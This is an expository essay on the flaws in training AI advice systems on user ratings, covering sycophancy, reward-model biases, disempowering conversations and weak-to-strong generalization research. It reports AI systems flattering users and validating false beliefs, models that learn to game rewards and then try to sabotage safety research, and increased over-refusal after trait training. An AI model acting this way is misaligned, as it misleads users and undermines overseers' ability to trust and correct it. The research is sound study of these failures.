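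People may also come to think better of an option because they chose it. Brehm (1956) asked people to rate household appliances, choose between two of them, and rate them again. Ratings rose for the chosen appliance and fell for the rejected one. Chen and Risen (2010) later showed that the usual analysis of such experiments can produce this pattern even if choosing doesn't change people's preferences, because the first ratings measure those preferences imperfectly and the choice gives further evidence of them.

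The same difficulty arises with advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a personal problem or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. People who followed advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who did not.

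The gap was almost identical in the hobby group. If it came from good advice helping with serious problems, one would expect it to be larger for people who had such problems. Self-justification could explain the result, but Luettgau and colleagues suggest other possibilities. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers randomized the topic of conversation, but participants chose whether to follow the advice.

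In the randomized comparison, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but the two groups' wellbeing was about equal at the follow-up. A developer who collected labels only from people who had followed the advice would have credited the advice with a benefit that this comparison does not support.

Advice can also change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll and colleagues, models this formally with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes choices over time and scores them with one fixed reward function. In the dynamic version, the person's reward function can change and the AI system can influence how, so the same event can score differently depending on which version of the person judges it.

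Suppose the woman scores moving at -3 and staying at 0 by her present values. Her values will change only if she moves, and she will then score the move at 2.

| Whose values count | Move | Stay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers now | -3 | 0 | Stay |
| Hers after the choice | 2 | 0 | Move |

An assistant trained on hindsight ratings would learn to recommend moving. It could do so without saying anything false, because she would be glad she had gone. Liang and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, since it assumes that her preferences stay fixed.

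The developer could use her present values instead, but then the assistant would resist changes she might welcome on reflection, such as coming to care less about status. The assistant could also recommend only what both sets of values support, but in this case it would have nothing to recommend. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for such situations and find that each one either can allow undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

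### Felt regret and technical regret

A shopper who returns a dishwasher shows felt regret, the wish that she had acted differently. People can feel regret about an AI system without regretting its advice. For example, in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned a five-day trial of relationship advice, partly to measure whether people regretted what they had told the model.

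In preference learning, regret usually means the value lost compared with the best available action, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann. Early RLHF researchers assumed that raters compare two clips by the total reward in each. Knox and colleagues (2024) proposed that raters instead judge how far the actions in each clip fall short of the best ones, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) explains. The two assumptions can imply different preferences when a clip ends before the consequences of its actions appear.

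To see how technical regret differs from felt regret, suppose moving has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the woman and a 30% chance of being worth -10. Moving then has an average value of 4, while staying is worth 0.

| What happens | Result | Technical regret | Felt regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves and it goes well | 10 | 0 | Unlikely |
| She moves and it goes badly | -10 | 0 | Likely |
| She stays | 0 | 4 | Perhaps none |

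Technical regret excludes luck, so it is closer than felt regret to what she would think of the decision on reflection. But nobody can calculate it without knowing how much each option is worth to her, which is the missing label.

Methods that minimize technical regret do not supply this information. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, train on the usual comparisons between pieces of text but interpret them as judgments of regret. They reason that people who read an unfinished answer imagine how it will continue and what else the writer could have done. They report better results on mathematics and human-preference benchmarks, and say their work addresses how to interpret feedback, not its scarcity. If raters overestimate the woman's chance of finding work, a method like this can only minimize regret as measured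 by their mistaken estimate.

Dandekar and colleagues add that raters' judgments depend on how capable they think the agent is. A short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but a bad one for a driver who makes mistakes. In their human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. In their simulations, training on labels given as if the agent were perfect often led to worse behaviour.

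Advice about the move raises a similar problem. A rater who assumes the woman will apply for jobs every day may approve of moving, when in fact she would become discouraged after two months. Hindsight simulation can account for this if the world model predicts what she would actually do.

### Following users for several weeks

Trials that randomly assign people to different AI systems and follow them for weeks can measure effects that people cannot report about themselves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to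 have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user.

These are the differences between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, on 0–100 scales except where the table gives standard deviations (SD):

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2, not significant |
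| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD, not significant |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Delaying the label would only partly correct this, because on average people still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at the twentieth conversation. Training on those later ratings would still reward the behaviour, but less strongly. Training on people's answers about whether they wanted more AI companionship would also reward it, although their health had not improved.

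A delay can make even less difference with sycophancy. In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day, or used no AI. Those with the sycophantic AI consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them, and felt increasingly understood by the AI. A developer who waited three weeks to collect the same ratings would still have concluded the sycophantic version was better.

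The harm appeared in answers to a different question, about satisfaction with real-life social interactions. People with the sycophantic AI gave an average rating of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, even though both groups spent about as much time with others. Nobody could have noticed a 0.19-point difference in her own life and traced it to a chatbot. Asking individual users to look back more carefully would not have revealed the harm, because it was visible only when comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups.

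The effect is small and the researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. A lower score also doesn't prove that people were worse off by their own considered standards, since someone may have good reason to become less satisfied with her friends. But the assistant has less direct influence over people's satisfaction with their social lives than over their ratings of the assistant.

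Using AI for several weeks can also improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of Flourish, an app built to support wellbeing. By the sixth week, people with the app scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the control group on self-reported positive feelings. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among people with the app. Without a control group, the app would have appeared to cause the whole decline.

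Repeated use can change people's opinions of an assistant regardless of its design. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's sense of an assistant's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly because of repeated use, not because the assistant had personal information about them. Comparing chatbots only with one another also can't show whether people would be better off without any of them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) therefore compares three weeks of conversation with Replika, a companion chatbot, with three weeks of word games.

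These trials label whole assistants rather than single replies. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the usual 80% power takes about 390 people in each group, so each comparison of two versions needs nearly 800 people for several weeks. A developer could run such trials to choose between a few finished versions of a model, but would still need labels that are easier to collect for training, perhaps including later ratings from users of live products.

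## What deployed systems show about ratings and later judgments

Companies that run AI products collect ratings from their users at almost no cost, and some users come back to say what happened after they took the advice. Unlike most experiments, these records involve real decisions. But users choose whether to rate a reply, and the companies decide what to publish.

### A GPT-4o update that its testers liked

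On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

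A small change in weights can make a flattering reply score higher than a frank one. Suppose the main signal gives the frank reply 2 and the flattering reply 1, while user ratings give them 0 and 3. If user ratings have 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the frank reply wins by 1.6 to 1.4. At 30%, the flattering reply wins by 1.6 to 1.4.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the release:

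| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

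Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less flattering account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, so return visits, which take days to measure, favoured the same version as the immediate ratings.

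The testers liked a model that many people ridiculed after its release, and the reason is unclear. The loudest critics may have been unlike the average user. Or people may have learned after the release what nobody in the test knew, that the model was telling everyone they were geniuses, and a compliment means less to someone who knows that everybody gets one. If the second explanation is right, this is a rare public case of better information changing people's verdict on an assistant, but neither account contains data that would settle the matter.

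User preferences had also shaped GPT-4o before April. According to passages quoted from *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning.

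### What OpenAI changed

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The commitment to block launches gives more power to the judgment of the company's staff, but it doesn't supply a better label from users.

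In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about how long they stayed. It also said that ChatGPT should not answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the person think it through. Developers don't need to label which choice is right for an assistant that follows this rule, but they still have to judge whether it helped the person think well.

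OpenAI continued to track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product, though they may also come back because they have become dependent on it. In research on ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing, OpenAI found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused them, since people who are already lonely may use chatbots more.

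GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In OpenAI's early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Some users complained that the new model was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

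### Why a good predictor made a bad reward

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical account of training on user behaviour. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both.

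The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as giving it a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions correlated highly with the main reward model and gave similar verdicts on which version was better. Even so, Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

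| Bias | What happens in the data | What training can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip early clarifying questions and rate the final answer | Long answers in place of questions |
| Ending bias | Users tend to give a thumbs-up as they say thank you and good night | Flattery and pleasantries |
| Uneven ratios | Some activities, such as romantic role-play, get a different mix of ratings from others | Nothing about quality, since the reward model can score the activity |
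| Confounding context | Users' mood earlier in the conversation predicts their rating | Earlier turns, whatever the latest reply is like |

The penalty on clarifying questions matters most for personal advice. Suppose the woman deciding whether to move would give an immediate answer a thumbs-up 12% of the time. If the assistant first asked what work she would accept, she would never rate the question, but 20% of the time she would give a thumbs-up to the better answer that followed. A reward model that scores each reply separately gives the question 0 and the immediate answer 0.12, so training teaches the assistant to stop asking, even though asking leads to more approval.

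Scoring the whole conversation would correct that mistake, because the question would share the credit for the later thumbs-up, but it would still reward flattery. A behaviour can also become more common even when the reward ignores it. When the team removed all emojis from the replies before scoring them, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying them from earlier in the conversations.

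The high correlation was measured on replies that had not yet been optimized for thumbs-ups. Goodhart's law applies once training begins, because a model that can earn reward with an effusive goodbye will add one after bad conversations too. Nie and colleagues therefore used the predictions only to help choose among several candidate replies, then trained the model on the chosen ones. This puts much less optimization pressure on the predictions than using them directly as a reward would.

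The team had seen the effects of optimizing too hard in version 12. A reward model trained on user traffic rated that version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, regularity of use barely changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It could set that threshold because it could measure what it was aiming for, which a developer who wants to serve people's considered preferences cannot do.

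Engagement is also weak evidence of whether people were glad to have used the characters. The measure of how much people used them covers only those who used them at all. If half the users spend 10 minutes a week and half spend 50, the average is 30. If all the light users leave, the average rises to 50, although nobody is spending more time. The separate measure of regularity would show the departures but not the reasons for them.

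### Approval of conversations that may mislead

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might leave people less able to see their situation clearly or act on their own values. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

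This risk, called disempowerment potential, takes three forms. An assistant can distort someone's beliefs about reality, for example by agreeing that her colleagues are conspiring against her. It can replace her value judgments, for example by declaring her partner toxic. It can also take over her actions, for example by writing messages that she sends word for word. Among severe cases, the potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

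The rates depend heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Advice about moving in with a partner therefore falls in the riskiest category. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations. The classifier is imprecise. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

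Conversations with potential for harm may not cause any, since someone may be right to let an assistant word a difficult letter, so Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred. They found that people had apparently adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. These people had ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, people had taken actions that did not reflect their values. Many had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and then written things like "it wasn't me". They found no such cases for value judgments.

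These rates are probably too low. The team examined each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who later regretted a message but said so only in a new conversation or never told Claude.

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-ups in each group with the share overall:

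| What was distorted | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Approval fell only where people tended to notice the harm, but the method partly guarantees this result. The classifier often recognized distorted actions and value judgments by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret seldom give a thumbs-up. It recognized distorted beliefs by what people did because of them, which requires no regret. So the last column shows that ratings reveal bad advice about actions when the person has already expressed regret, but not that they reveal it in general.

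The higher approval in the middle column may also arise because people who want validation give higher ratings in general. For example, they might approve of 85% of replies regardless of content, while everyone else approves of 75%. Because assistants mostly validate the people who ask for it, validating conversations would then get higher ratings even if validation had no effect on ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same people would have rated a franker reply. Controlled studies of flattery do make that comparison, and they suggest that at least part of the effect is real.

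A company's reward model does not necessarily share the biases in its users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more candidates did not much change how often the selected reply was disempowering. The preference model therefore lacked the bias toward such replies that users' thumbs-ups would suggest, but it did not much reduce them either.

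### What people watch and what they say they want

Social media companies have dealt with the gap between behaviour and judgment for longer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each participant with those the participant would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm, which relied on predicted engagement, favoured tweets that expressed anger or hostility to political opponents. Participants slightly preferred its selection overall, but not its selection of political tweets.

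Each person judged tweets from both feeds, so differences between users can't explain the result. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have reduced people's exposure to the other side's views. Someone might regret that on reflection, and saying whether they want to see a tweet takes no more reflection than giving an ordinary RLHF label.

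In an earlier paper, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Milli, Belli and Hardt treated a tweet's value to its reader as a latent variable and used likes, clicks and replies as evidence about it. Nobody can tell from those signals alone which hidden quantity is value, so they assumed that anyone who pressed Twitter's "See less often" button had not valued the tweet, and used that assumption to infer what the other signals meant. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable, but it is modest, and other people can inspect it.

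Platforms also ask users directly. Facebook announced in 2019 that it would use surveys to predict which links people would consider worth their time. YouTube said in 2021 that it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict what they would have said and checks it against answers it kept out of the training data. This check measures the model's accuracy only for the kind of people who answer surveys.

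A company with such labels may still not act on them. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Facebook had tested demoting posts that its users were likely to call "bad for the world". People saw fewer of those posts but opened Facebook less often, and the company adopted a weaker version of the change.

### Missing ratings and later regret

If users rate 1% of conversations and 90% of those ratings are positive, the share of all conversations that users would rate positively could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of volunteers does not narrow this range much. To narrow it, a developer would have to contact a random sample of users, including those who stopped using the product, and persuade most of them to reply.

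Even a complete set of later judgments would need interpreting. Many of the people who regretted sending messages drafted by Claude had just been rejected or blocked. Some may have realized that the words did not express what they felt, while others may have judged the advice by its outcome.

Lasting satisfaction is no easier to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a small group of users was begging OpenAI not to shut down GPT-4o. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". These people had used the model for much longer than any A/B test lasts, and some had compared it with its successors, so their responses would count strongly in GPT-4o's favour on a measure of long-term satisfaction. They may have valued a warmth they would still want after reflection, and OpenAI said it had taken such feedback into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.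 Or the model may have created the attachment that made them want to keep it. An investigator can check a user's belief in a conspiracy against the facts, however satisfied the user is, but has no similar way to check whether someone is right to miss GPT-4o.

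## Whether training on flawed labels can give behaviour better than the labels

Ratings from users and contractors have flaws that a developer cannot fully correct, but training on them may still produce better behaviour than the ratings themselves favour. Similarly, a student who has read many French novels can end up writing better French than the tutor who marks her exercises, because the tutor only has to remind her of what she has already learned. A large language model's training text contains a great deal about what people want, so flawed labels might serve mainly to indicate which task the model should do.

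Researchers test this idea on tasks where they have the correct answers. They train a model only on worse answers, then score it against the correct ones.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the experiment that later studies have built on. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model to stand in for the people. They trained this weak teacher on correct labels, then used it to label new examples, and it made some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels alone. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling for how well the student could have done.

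Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student - weak teacher) / (ceiling - weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of 0, and one that reached the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | With the best extra method |
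|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8 for the weakest teacher and largest student, up from about 0.25 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels up in steps |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4, but only by using the correct answers to decide when to stop training |

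The jump to 0.8 came from blending the teacher's label with the student's own answer, after rounding the student's answer to 1 for true or 0 for false. Suppose the teacher gives a 60% probability that a statement is true, while the student leans toward false. If the student's answer gets 75% of the weight, the training target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15, and the student becomes surer that the statement is false. This helps when the student's first guess is usually better than the teacher's. On personal advice, a student whose first guess is to side with the user would become surer of that guess, even if it was wrong.

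### The task closest to preferences

Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to the woman's case, and it had the worst results. If the teacher agreed with the human labellers on 65% of comparisons and the ceiling was 75%, a student with a PGR of 0.1 would agree with them on 66%.

The correct answers in this task were the labellers' own choices between replies, so a PGR of 1 would mean only that the student predicted those choices as well as a model trained on them directly. In the woman's case, the hidden correct answer would be the evening rating, and the flawed label would be a small model's guess at it. The experiment tested whether a model can recover ratings from a small model's poor guesses at them, and mostly it could not. It did not test whether training on ratings can get closer to considered preferences.

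Burns and colleagues leave open why the results were so much better on the language benchmarks than on predicting labellers' preferences. One possible reason is that a large model already has the concept of a correct answer to a science question, whereas which reply a labeller picked depends partly on who the labellers were. If so, the low score on preferences is less discouraging than it looks, because a student can fail to reproduce the labellers' quirks and still learn which replies are better. The experiment can't test this, because it counts every disagreement with the labellers as an error. Extra training on the text of the replies, without preference labels, raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, which fits the idea that students do better when the relevant concepts are already prominent in the model.

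Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) later tested whether gains on one set of preferences carry over to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, they trained reward models on one dataset of comparisons and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as helpfulness, that had different prompts and raters. With ordinary training, students averaged 1.0 percentage points below the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on and 6.4 points below it on the others. About 5.2 points of that 6.4-point gap would have remained even if the training labels had been correct.

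Most of the loss therefore came from changing datasets rather than from the weak teacher. The datasets differ in several ways, so Le and colleagues can't say which difference was responsible. They reduced the 6.4 points to 5.5 by penalizing changes to the large model's internal representations during training. The result suggests that a developer's few hundred careful verdicts on moves and careers, even if correct, may help little with questions about other subjects, such as medical treatment.

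Le and colleagues also found that PGR can mislead. One student had a PGR of more than 15 on its own dataset, because the ceiling was only about a tenth of a point above the teacher and the student happened to gain more than a point. The same student did slightly worse than its teacher on another dataset.

### Mistakes that a student can copy

How much a student improves on its labels depends on whether it can predict their errors, as well as on how many there are. Burns and colleagues showed this with science questions. They built a teacher that used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of its answers. The student did barely better than the teacher. When they instead used correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's error rate, the student did much better than its labels.

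In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to every prompt stating what the teacher thought the answer was. A student could then match its labels just by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and the blending method's PGR fell from around 0.8 to 0.05. One would expect this if predicting the raters fits the data better than tracking what they care about.

The result matters because a large model can probably copy people's mistakes more easily than it can copy a small model's. In the main experiments, larger students reproduced fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. A language model would learn little about a smaller model's errors from its training text, but much of that text was written by people who enjoy agreement and overlook inconvenient facts. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic.

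They also warn that the training text may have contained the answers. To test this, they experimented with image models that had never been trained on labels. The teacher scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.4, so students can improve on their teachers even when the answers weren't in their earlier training data. But the researchers had correct labels for those images to train the ceiling model on, and nobody could train one on what people would want with full information.

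Stopping training early can keep a student from learning the teacher's mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between teacher and student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about 0.05 there and by about 0.15 on the language benchmarks. Burns and colleagues chose that moment using the correct answers, which they call cheating.

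*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. A developer can measure this disagreement without correct labels. But a student that answered at random would also disagree with its teacher, so the guarantee holds only if the assumptions do. The paper also recommends using a more accurate teacher and training the student less on the teacher's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) raises the untested concern that a teacher with bad aims could pass them on to its student.

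### Correct labels for easy cases only

A developer could instead collect labels only for cases that people can be trusted to get right, and hope the model extends the pattern to harder cases. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with the right moves as labels. The puzzles' difficulty ratings are based on how people do on them. The training often improved the models' performance on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, the models did no better than without it, and sometimes slightly worse.

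Other results conflict. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Hase and colleagues in which training on easy questions was almost as good as training on hard ones, even for answering hard questions. It also cites Sun and colleagues, who found that reward models trained on easy problems can work on hard ones, while language models trained directly on the easy problems may not. That would be encouraging for preference training, which relies on reward models.

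Kordi and colleagues suspected that some of the conflict came from using people's ideas of difficulty. They instead estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using the Bradley-Terry formula with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the scores of two replies. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped less the further the test level was from the training level, and it left some models worse than before.

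People were also poor at identifying what was easy for models. The number of reasoning steps in a problem correlated with its difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and at -0.08 in another. The cases a developer chooses because they seem clear to people may therefore not be easy for a model. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the two hardest of five difficulty levels did better at every level than models trained on the easier three. Hard cases may be the most useful to label, but for considered preferences they are the ones with no labels.

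Weak-to-strong generalization matches reflective preferences more closely than easy-to-hard generalization does. Easy-to-hard experiments need labels that are known to be right, and even people who deliberate for a week can share a mistake. The hard cases also differ in kind from the easy ones. A hard mathematics problem often needs more of the same reasoning as an easy one, but weighing a career against living with a partner is not a harder version of checking how many employers are hiring. The easy-to-hard design does fit factual claims in advice, since a developer can check some of them and hope that accuracy extends to the others.

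### Good traits that spread

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) examines whether good behaviour learned from a small amount of training spreads to situations the training didn't cover. The researchers picked 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait under pressure, and each conversation came with criteria for a good reply. In one, a user writing a blog post asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good reply withdraws the claim.

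These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model got the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, including tests of deception, cheating on programming tasks, safety and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores on three evaluations got significantly worse.

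Two further runs make it less likely that the model improved only because its training data resembled the tests. In one, all the trait conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the other, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. Seeing the conversations was not enough, since the model improved significantly on none of the ten evaluations they checked, compared with seven when it was rewarded for the traits.

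Some of the gain came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, while the comparison model refused 13.2% and 1.5%. When neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The labels in this study were good by the researchers' own standards, so the study is evidence that good labels can have wide effects, but it provides little evidence about whether models can improve on bad ones. The results are encouraging for the parts of advice that people can check, since an assistant with these traits would be more likely to tell the woman how few jobs there are and to admit what it can't predict. But the evaluations compare replies with criteria that somebody wrote, and Jagadeesh and colleagues do not claim that their traits settle which values AI should have.

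It is also risky to assume that a model which does well on many evaluations does well by a standard nobody has measured. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.11, so a model's score on one was a poor guide to its score on another, although trait training raised many scores together.

### Rewarded flaws that spread

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model to give inaccurate and unsafe medical advice, its score on general questions about alignment fell by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of a model that had first been through trait training fell by only 0.07 after the same medical training. But the first model had been through no reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training on traits.

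Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave in unrelated settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models information about ways to cheat, then trained them on tasks where cheating earned a reward. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

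A developer who rewards evening ratings might therefore teach an assistant other behaviour besides flattery. How much is uncertain, because these experiments rewarded plainly wrong conduct, and rewarding a mild habit, such as agreeing too readily, may affect other behaviour less.

What a model learns from a reward also depends on how the training data present the behaviour. Wichers and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. Models trained this way were less likely to misbehave later, when the instructions no longer asked for it. Plausibly, the model learns to follow an unusual instruction, and training does less to change how it behaves without one. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar change limited how far cheating led to other misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that documents explaining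 why a behaviour was desirable improved a model more than examples of the behaviour alone.

Inoculation is useful here because the developer has to describe the flaw but doesn't need correct labels. A developer who knows that raters reward agreement could train a model on their ratings with an instruction to please the user, then remove the instruction before release. The developer would not have to know whether the woman should move. But this only works for flaws that somebody has noticed.

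### Carrying the results over

A system can score well even against hidden answers and still have learned the wrong thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall two well-known cases. One system, rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, learned to run to the right. Another, trained to detect pneumonia, learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. A tester can expose the first system's error by moving the coin. To do the same with advice about the move, a tester would need cases where what pleases the woman differs from what she would want on reflection, and would have to know what she would want on reflection.

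A developer could run part of this test by using evening ratings as the flawed labels and verdicts after a week of inquiry as the hidden answers. Suppose evening ratings match the later verdicts 70% of the time, a model trained on the ratings matches them 76% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR would then be 0.6. This result would be much more relevant than any from science questions or chess, but it would still measure progress only toward what people think after a week.

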